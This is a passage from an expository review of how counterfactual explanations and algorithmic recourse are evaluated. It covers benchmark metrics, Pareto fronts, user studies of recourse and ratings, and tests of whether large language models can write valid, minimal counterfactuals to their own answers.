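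Averaging over models also hides differences. *CEL* pools its results for logistic regression and neural networks, and shows the spread in box plots. In Recourse Bench, the distance-only generator's validity was 100 per cent for the linear credit model and 70 per cent for the neural network, so a pooled figure of 85 per cent would be wrong for both.

### Features that should not change

Moreira and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual measures give misleading results for any generator that doesn't guarantee plausibility. They call a counterfactual plausible if it leaves features such as sex and age unchanged, which is a narrower requirement than closeness to real data.

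Their example is a decision tree that predicts diabetes for a 34-year-old woman. The counterfactual from Growing Spheres, which had the best proximity and sparsity on this dataset, changed her age to 39. The one from Wachter and colleagues' generator changed her age to 81, added ten pregnancies and nearly doubled her body mass index. DiCE, which the researchers had set not to change age or pregnancies, reduced her skin thickness from 33 to 9.9. Distance and sparsity alone can't show that the first counterfactual is useless as advice.

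The newer results support this warning. PROBE's second place for proximity on the credit data is an example, because the benchmark was supposed to keep sex and age group fixed. Stępka and colleagues found the same problem in the Adult data, where 18 of the 77 valid counterfactuals they collected for one person changed that person's race, sex or native country.

But an evaluator can easily detect the problem by calculating the share of counterfactuals that leave the fixed features unchanged, as Stępka and colleagues do. Neither 2026 benchmark includes this share among its main results. The warning also applies mainly to recourse, not to audits for discrimination.

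The evidence is more mixed if plausibility means closeness to real data. On the credit data, the distance-only generator ranks first for proximity and fifth for plausibility, so a generator with no plausibility requirement can still score well. The use of neighbours from both classes may partly explain this.

Moreira and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that the type of model has no significant effect on the counterfactuals has also held up badly. In Recourse Bench, PROBE's validity on Adult falls from 100 per cent for the linear model to 26 per cent for the neural network, and the validity of another generator, LARR, falls from 100 per cent to zero on COMPAS. Even in the 2022 data, the average L1 distance for Growing Spheres on diabetes was 0.04 for the decision tree and 0.31 for the neural network. Two of the other generators had exactly the same distances for all three models on the breast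 cancer data, which suggests that their output didn't depend on the model.

### Measures the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark measures faithfulness as Altmeyer and colleagues define it, which is closeness to what the model has learned. The density model in *CEL* uses the classifier's predictions as labels, but it still describes real cases rather than inputs generated from the classifier. Recourse Bench includes two other generators from Altmeyer and colleagues but not ECCCo, which they designed for faithfulness.

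The benchmarks also lack any measure of cost other than distance, such as percentile shifts, causal costs or costs learned from people's choices. This is a particular problem for EMC-COLS, because its third place for proximity is weak evidence of how well it suits people's unknown preferences. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distances are only proxies for how actionable a counterfactual is, and plan to add causal methods.

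The results also don't include the exact minimum distance for comparison, although it would be easy to calculate for a linear model. A low rank for proximity could therefore mean that a generator searched badly or that it was designed to accept a larger distance to satisfy another aim.

Recourse Bench tests whether recourse remains valid when the training data change. The researchers generated counterfactuals for a model trained on the German credit data and checked them on a model trained on a corrected version, South German Credit. For neural networks, the share of valid counterfactuals from APAS, a method designed for such changes, fell from 92 to 42 per cent. LARR stayed at 100 per cent, although it had found no counterfactuals on COMPAS.

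### The Pareto front

When there are several measures and no agreed weights, an evaluator can still discard any counterfactual that another dominates. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of counterfactuals that no other dominates.

The same test works on the average scores of the ten generators in the credit table. EMC-COLS has the same validity as DiCE and Growing Spheres and beats both on the other three measures, so it dominates them. The distance-only generator dominates PROBE and C-CHVAE in the same way. The six generators that are not dominated form the front. If all 22 generators are included, the front has eight.

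The front depends on which measures the evaluator includes:

| Measures | Generators on the front |
|---|---|
| Proximity and plausibility | Distance-only, FACE, CFVAE |
| With sparsity added | Also CoGS and EMC-COLS |
| With validity added | Also Proplace |

Proplace joins only at the last step because FACE has better averages for proximity, plausibility and sparsity. But FACE failed for seven of the 50 people, while Proplace failed for none. An evaluator who ignored validity would discard Proplace in favour of FACE, even though FACE's averages may look better because of those failures.

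A front based on averages can also hide good counterfactuals, because a generator that is worse on average may still produce the best one for a particular person. Stępka and colleagues therefore compare counterfactuals one person at a time. For the person in the Adult data, nine generators produced 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid and 18 changed a fixed feature, which left 59. Of these, 13 were on the Pareto front for proximity, plausibility and the share of neighbours in the desired class.

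Thirteen is still a lot for one person to consider. To choose one, Stępka and colleagues use the ideal point method:

1. Scale every measure so that it runs from 0 to 1 on the front.
2. Combine the best value of each measure into an imaginary ideal counterfactual.
3. Choose the real counterfactual whose scores are closest to the ideal.

In the Adult example, the method chose a counterfactual that raised the person's capital gains from 0 to 17,327 and changed nothing else. This counterfactual is a good compromise between the three measures, but none of them reflects how hard it would be to make that much money from investments.

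Removing an option that nobody would pick can also change which method is chosen. Of the six generators on the credit front, Proplace is closest to the ideal, at a distance of 0.61, followed by EMC-COLS at 0.71, and CFVAE is furthest away. If CFVAE is removed, EMC-COLS comes first at 0.72 and Proplace drops to fourth of five at 1.26. CFVAE's counterfactuals are so far from the original input that they make the other differences in proximity look small. Without them, Proplace has the worst proximity on the front.

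## User studies: whether the scores match people's judgements

The benchmark scores all come from formulas, without input from people who might receive the counterfactuals. User studies can provide that input, but they vary in whether they measure how much people like an explanation, whether they are willing to act on it, or whether they learn from it. A counterfactual that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

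Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, 2024) asked people whether a recourse was a good reason for a refusal and whether they would carry it out. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 2026) collected ratings of quality. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, 2022) used a game to measure learning. They cite a review in which only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations included tests with users.

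### Accepting a recourse and acting on it

Tominaga and colleagues recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. They imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as education, job position and working hours. Two weeks later, the participants learned that an AI system had refused the loan, and each saw five recourses.

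The researchers refused everyone under a fixed rule that no loan could exceed a quarter of the applicant's income. Someone who earned 3 million yen and asked for 1 million would have needed an income of 4 million. The participants never learned the rule. The researchers left income out of the recourses because otherwise every recourse would have recommended a higher income. Each recourse showed the profile of a real person whose income was high enough. For each participant, the researchers chose one profile with very few changes, one at a very small distance and three at random. They excluded impossible changes, such as losing a degree.

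The researchers measured sparsity, and they measured proximity as the L1 distance scaled by range. Participants answered both questions on a scale from 1 (strongly no) to 7 (strongly yes). The researchers removed 72 recourses that included a change the participant considered impossible, which left 1,738. They then fitted smooth curves to the answers, allowing for differences between participants.

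| Question | Average answer | Link with sparsity | Link with proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a reasonable explanation for the refusal? | 3.3 | None found (p = 1.00) | None found (p = 0.35) |
| Would you carry it out? | 2.6 | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

People were most willing to act at the smallest distances. Their willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. The paper doesn't report a standardised effect size for this decline. Its F statistics (18.5 for sparsity and 20.8 for proximity) make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how much a shorter distance helps. The low average shows that most people were reluctant to carry out the recourses at all.

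The participants' comments help to explain why the two questions gave different results. One person, whose recourse was to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of zero to two, called the profiles "almost same" and rejected the explanation. Another responded to a small change in education with "That's it?" People who saw very different profiles sometimes accepted the explanation because they blamed their own shortcomings. But small changes appealed to people as actions to take, and one participant would have changed their working hours "in a heartbeat".

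The instructions may have affected these answers, because they told participants that the AI proposed plans with "minimal change costs". Someone who saw ten changes may have concluded that nothing less would be enough. The distance formula is also a rough measure of effort, since starting to use LinkedIn adds 1 to the distance, the same as moving from a rented home to an owned one.

Tominaga and colleagues conclude that generators should set a firm upper limit on distance. Their results also suggest that slightly shortening a recourse that is too demanding has little effect on people's willingness to act. Answers varied a lot between individuals, which is consistent with the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, where proximity matched people's choices in only 63.81 per cent of cases.

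### The trust score and completeness

Liedeker and colleagues compared people's ratings with seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the original input |
| Closeness | Average L1 distance from the counterfactual to the five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
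| Oracle score | Probability of the target class according to the model, multiplied by its probability according to a second classifier |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to its predicted class than to any other |
| Completeness | Share of the most important features' total importance that belongs to the changed features |

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the trust score to judge whether a classifier's prediction is likely to be correct. They found that it did this better than the classifier's own confidence. For a counterfactual, the formula is

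trust score(x') = d_other / d_pred

where d_pred is the average distance from x' to the three nearest training cases in the class that the model predicts for x'. The researchers calculate the same average for every other class, and d_other is the smallest of these. Suppose counterfactual B, with its extra 5,000 in savings, is on average 0.5 from the three nearest past borrowers who repaid and 1.0 from the three nearest who defaulted. Its trust score is 2.0. Like the neighbour ratio, the trust score uses real data and depends on the model only for the predicted class.

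Completeness uses SHAP, which assigns each feature an importance φ for the prediction on the original input:

completeness(x, x') = (sum of |φₖ| over the top five features that change) / (sum of |φₖ| over the top five features)

For a linear model with unrelated features, φ is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The lender's five past applicants have an average salary of 107,000 and average savings of 36,400. The applicant's salary therefore accounts for 32,000 points of the gap between their score and the average, and their savings account for 5 × 11,400 = 57,000. Counterfactual A, which changes only salary, has a completeness of 32,000 / 89,000 = 0.36, and B has 0.64.

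A counterfactual that changes both features scores 1 for completeness, however small the changes are, so completeness tends to conflict with sparsity. Completeness is the only one of the seven metrics that takes into account which features the model relies on.

### Ratings of 85 counterfactuals

The study used three datasets, about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees on each, and used a generator that steers its search towards typical examples of the target class. The generator found valid counterfactuals for slightly under half of the test cases. The researchers chose 85 of these counterfactuals, with a wide range of scores.

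Each of 167 online participants rated 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main significant correlations with ratings |
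|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None |
| All | 85 | Trust score with combined quality: 0.307 |

The correlations for single datasets cover several of the rating questions as well as combined quality. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in combined quality (0.307² = 0.094). The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. This may be partly because opposite patterns in different datasets cancelled out. According to Liedeker and colleagues, people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom data, whereas most correlations in the obesity data were in the opposite direction, which suggested a preference for more comprehensive explanations.

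These directions depend on how the researchers coded the answers. The questionnaire ran from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a low number is a good rating, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the correlations use the original numbers, people preferred more and larger changes in the mushroom data, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. The strength of the correlations would be the same either way.

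Some evidence supports this alternative reading. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, an earlier study by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, asked 280 people the same questions about credit decisions. About 35 per cent of answers rated explanations with one feature as detailed enough, compared with 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three. Participants were also more positive about understandability than about detail. In the 2026 study, understandability has the lowest average of the five questions (1.87), which suggests that at least the published averages use the original coding.

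The researchers also tested whether several metrics together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of predictive model, and calculated R² on counterfactuals not used in training. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value means worse than that. Random forests did best, with a mean R² of −0.47, while linear regression averaged −1.25.

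Adding metrics didn't reliably help. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached 0.33. The best results got worse with more than four metrics. The 0.33 is probably too optimistic, because it is the highest of 127 results.

Poor predictions are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. Each predictive model learned from only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, so a model with seven metrics could easily fit noise. Participants also often disagreed, which made the ratings noisy. If noise made up half the variance in the average ratings, even a metric that measured perceived quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with those ratings.

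With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more, and would often have missed smaller ones. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough because a metric that could replace human ratings would correlate strongly with them. This is reasonable for a replacement, but a metric with a weaker correlation might still be useful alongside human ratings.

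All the counterfactuals also came from one generator, which tends to produce typical cases, so the participants may have seen few very odd ones. Most participants were probably not experts on mushrooms or heart disease, and a cardiologist might rate the same explanations quite differently.

### Learning from the closest counterfactuals

Kuhl and colleagues designed a game in which players fed a pack of aliens without knowing which plants were good for them. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. The tree was trained on data in which growth increased with the number of leaves of plant 2, but only if there were one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

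After every second round, players saw which choices would have led to better results. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received plausible ones, which the researchers defined as counterfactuals that appear in the training data.

People shown the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than people shown plausible ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought seeing typical cases would help people learn how the data are distributed. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after quality checks, 40 with the closest counterfactuals and 34 with plausible ones. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = 0.017), but the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.029). The groups differed by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over the whole game, the difference was not significant (p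 = 0.11).

The late gap may exaggerate the difference in skill because pack size compounds. A player whose pack grows by 50 per cent in each of four rounds ends up with 5.1 times as many aliens, and one whose pack grows by 30 per cent ends up with 2.9 times as many. The quality checks also removed more people from the plausible group (16 of 50) than from the other (10 of 50), and one of the checks depended on how people played. (The paper seems to print the t values for rounds 11 and 12 in the wrong order. With the order corrected, the p value of 0.012 for round 11 doesn't account for testing 12 rounds, so the evidence for round 12 is much stronger.)

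The group that did better at feeding didn't show better knowledge of the rules. When asked which plants mattered, the closest group got an average of 2.9 out of 5 right and the plausible group got 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also rated the feedback almost equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64 on average), so ratings alone would not have shown the difference in performance.

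Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals were easier to learn from because they differed less from what the player had just done. The players also knew nothing about alien diets, so they could not recognise a typical case. Loan applicants have some idea of a normal income and might benefit more from counterfactuals near real data. The researchers limit their conclusion to beginners exploring an unfamiliar system.

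### Why ratings cannot establish faithfulness

Someone who rates a counterfactual sees the original input, the altered input and the model's decisions, but not how the model works, so they can't check whether the explanation reflects it. Counterfactual B looks the same whether it comes from the lender in the loan example or from one that ignores salary, so people have no reason to rate it differently.

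The car loan study shows that people's acceptance of a recourse can be misleading. None of the 16 features in the recourses affected the decision, which depended only on income and the size of the loan. A participant who followed a recourse without earning more would have been refused again. Yet one person gave the highest rating to a recourse that included going from employee to company president, with the comment "The career is too different". The average rating of 3.3 suggests that many people had doubts, but nobody saw the real reason for the refusal, so the study can't show whether people would have rated it higher.

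People can also reject an explanation that is true. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, participants had to judge plausibility from what they already knew about mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. If a model has learned something strange, an accurate explanation of it will seem implausible. For example, an applicant who could get the loan by saving another 400, because of the accidental pocket in the lender's model, might well doubt that such a small change would be enough.

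The alien game comes closer to testing what people understand about a model, because the model's output determines whether the pack grows. But it doesn't show that the closest counterfactuals were more faithful than the plausible ones. The two kinds differed in how well people used them, but both came from the same decision tree and showed choices that would have led to better results.

Researchers could test whether people's ratings depend on faithfulness by showing them true and deliberately false explanations of the same decisions. They could also ask people to predict the model's decisions on new cases, then compare those predictions with the model's actual decisions.

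## Language models that write their own counterfactuals

A loan model can only score inputs, so its counterfactuals must come from a separate generator. A large language model can both classify a text and rewrite it, so users can ask it for a counterfactual to its own answer. Kalyvas and colleagues tested how well this works in a September 2026 study.

### Asking a model to flip its own answer

Their test has three steps:

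1. The model classifies a text, for example a film review as positive or negative.
2. The same model rewrites the text, with as few changes as possible, so that its answer should change.
3. The model classifies the rewritten text.

The flip rate is the share of rewrites that change the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues call it faithfulness, but it is the same as validity because both of their tasks have only two possible answers.

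*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced a self-consistency check for counterfactuals that language models write themselves. Earlier researchers had used similar checks on explanations from separate algorithms. In the paper's example, Llama 2 advises against hiring someone with a biology degree for a senior software job. When the user asks for an edit to the résumé of five words or fewer that would change the answer, the model replaces the degree with one in computer science. It then approves the edited résumé.

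The last step has to take place in a new chat session. Otherwise the model may give the desired answer only because the earlier conversation asked for it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured this effect on school maths problems, which models had to rewrite so that the answer became a specified new number. After a simple request for a rewrite, a Mistral model gave the target number 86 per cent of the time with the earlier conversation still visible, and 0 per cent of the time in a new session.

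### Measuring changes to a text

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1:

normalised edit distance = edit distance / max(|x|, |x'|)

closeness = 1 − normalised edit distance

Here are two rewrites of "The film was dull":

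| Rewrite | Words edited | Normalised edit distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was gripping | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| I loved every minute | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both would probably turn a negative answer into a positive one, and the flip rate counts them equally. The distance also depends on the unit. If we count characters instead of words, the first rewrite has a distance of 8/21 = 0.38.

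Semantic similarity is meant to compare meanings instead of wording. A separate neural network, MPNet, converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

semantic similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two reviews of the same film can score highly on similarity even when their verdicts are opposite. The rewritten reviews from the largest Llama model had an average similarity of 0.974 to the originals, although the model gave most of them the opposite label. The similarity measure therefore seems to reflect the subject of a review more than its verdict.

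Kalyvas and colleagues also propose a measure called evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP), which uses passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label:

ESMP = edits inside marked passages / all edits

They illustrate their prompts with a review that says a movie was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". One rewrite calls it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which changes 7 of the 11 words, a distance of 0.64. Another replaces only "dull", "predictable" and "failed", a distance of 0.27. If annotators had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage", five of the seven edits in the first rewrite would be inside the marked passages, for an ESMP of 0.71. All three edits in the second rewrite would be inside them, for an ESMP of 1.

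A high ESMP shows that the model edits what people consider relevant. If a model's answer depends on a word that no annotator marked, changing that word lowers the score, even though the edit reveals the real reason for the answer.

### Flip rates and the size of edits

The study covered four Llama models (versions 3.1 and 3.2, with 1 to 70 billion parameters) and six Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 72 billion). The models judged film reviews and decided whether one sentence follows from another. The technical reports for the two families date from July and December 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

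Larger models were much better at flipping their own answers. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Across both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The researchers also compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a minimal rewrite. A second kept the first two steps in one conversation and had the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. A third asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. It had the highest closeness in 15 of the 20 combinations and the highest ESMP also in 15.

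The table shows six of the models on film reviews:

| Model | Flip rate, plain prompt | Flip rate, word list | Closeness, plain prompt | Closeness, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 0.78 | 0.89 |

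The two largest Qwen models made smaller edits but produced fewer flips. The Llama models and Qwen 7B improved on both measures. In the full results, faithfulness did not generally decline from the plain prompt to the word-list prompt, although Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the word-list prompt lowers it. The flip rate rose in 11 of the 20 combinations and fell in nine, with an average gain of about 1 percentage point. The clearest pattern was a drop for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

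An edit can also score high on closeness but fail to change the model's answer. With the word-list prompt, the smallest Llama model made small edits that almost never changed its answer. The paper doesn't report whether its closeness averages include these failed edits.

A model's success depends on the task as much as the prompt. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters flipped 99 per cent of its answers about short film reviews, but its successful rewrites had an average edit distance of 72 per cent. When the prompt simply asked for a rewrite of the maths problems, none of the seven models reached the target number in a new session more than 13 per cent of the time. Asking the models to first identify the parts of the problem behind their answer raised one Mistral model's success rate from 0 to more than 70 per cent, but none of the other six exceeded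 10 per cent.

In one of those problems, a box of sweets had a final weight of 16 pounds, and the model had to edit the problem so that the answer became 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 in the new session. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. This failure may show only that the model is bad at arithmetic, and success with film reviews may require little more than knowing which words are positive.

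### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

A closeness of 0.78 doesn't show how much smaller the edit could have been, because nobody can search every possible text for the nearest one that flips the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features, such as a house's area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked each model about every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset. They could then look up the nearest counterfactual, x_min, and calculate how far the model's own counterfactual overshot it:

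excess distance = d(x, x') − d(x, x_min)

They used Gower's distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The versions of the last three date from February to April 2025. Each model received one prompt that simply asked for a counterfactual and another that asked for the smallest change that would work. These are the results for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model:

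| Task | Valid, simple prompt | Excess distance | Valid, minimal prompt | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

The excess distances cover only valid counterfactuals. With the minimal prompt, the share of valid counterfactuals ranged from 10 to 67 per cent across all models and tasks, and no model found an exact nearest counterfactual more than 32 per cent of the time.

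The simple prompt often produced extreme answers. When o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That house is clearly expensive, but it doesn't show where o3's predictions cross $1.5 million. A minimal counterfactual would, because it implies that o3 predicts $1.5 million or less for every house closer to the original.

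Unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 on the income task. When the researchers reworded the question in 50 ways, 91.4 per cent of the model's invalid counterfactuals failed every time. Trouble with the distance formula can't explain the results for o3, because o3 correctly picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

A more likely cause is that the models can't predict their own answers well. In 30 reasoning transcripts from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Instructing it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

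The task is also harder than rewriting a film review. Someone can make a negative review clearly positive by changing a few words, without knowing exactly where the model's boundary lies. To change a house's listed features as little as possible, they would need to know whether the model's answer changes at 3,000 or 3,500 square feet.

### What a successful flip shows

Suppose a model classifies every review that contains the word "film" as negative, including "The film was dull." Rewriting that review as "I loved every minute" would flip the answer because it drops "film", but a reader would probably conclude that the model had responded to the praise. Rewriting it as "The film was gripping" would not flip the answer, which would show that this conclusion was wrong. Minimality helps because a successful rewrite that changes fewer words leaves fewer possible reasons for the new answer.

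Even a successful one-word edit doesn't show that the model has information about what caused its first answer. Most people would guess that replacing "dull" with "gripping" makes a review positive, and a model can learn this from human writing without any information about its own workings. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass the test by imitating people well enough at both classifying and rewriting.

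Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They consider this agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could use different internal processes to answer and to explain. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if an edit changes a model's output, the model does depend on the edited part of the input.

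These positions are compatible. A flip is equally good evidence of how the model responds to a particular change whether the model or a person wrote the edit. To find out whether the model has special knowledge of itself, researchers need to compare its explanations with those from another source.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made such a comparison for explanations in ordinary prose. (Mayne also led the study of decision boundaries.) They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models tried to predict how each one would answer a similar case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

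gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent, so their explanations contained useful information. However, explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful. A model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, which suggests some self-knowledge but not much. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

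An outside investigator can also find a revealing counterfactual by trial and error. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), one language model edits prompts to explain another's unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, even though the code worked the same way. Because the edit is tiny and the reason for the error is hard to guess, this counterfactual is far more informative than a flipped film review. Repeating each prompt 30 times also makes it less likely that the change was due to chance.

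A model could run such experiments on itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation, and proposes letting them query a separate copy of themselves. A model with this access could test each rewrite before offering it. It would then find valid counterfactuals by searching, as an ordinary generator does, instead of relying on self-knowledge.

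### Why cost of achievement rarely applies to text

The cost of achievement is meaningful only when somebody wants a different decision and can change the facts behind it. In sentiment classification, usually nobody needs a film review to be positive, and replacing "dull" with "gripping" doesn't improve the film. The edit can help explain the classifier, but it doesn't correspond to an action whose cost we could measure.

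Cost of achievement is meaningful when a text describes a person, but edit distance measures it poorly. In the résumé example, replacing "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS" changes two words, but earning the computer science degree would take years. Deleting a long paragraph about hobbies would be a much larger edit and take the applicant almost no effort. An evaluator would have to identify the facts that changed and estimate the cost of changing each one, as for a loan application.

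Edit distance better approximates a person's effort when they need to change the text itself. For instance, if a moderation system blocks someone's post, they can reword it and try again. But they may prefer a complete rewrite that preserves the post's meaning to a one-word edit that reverses it.
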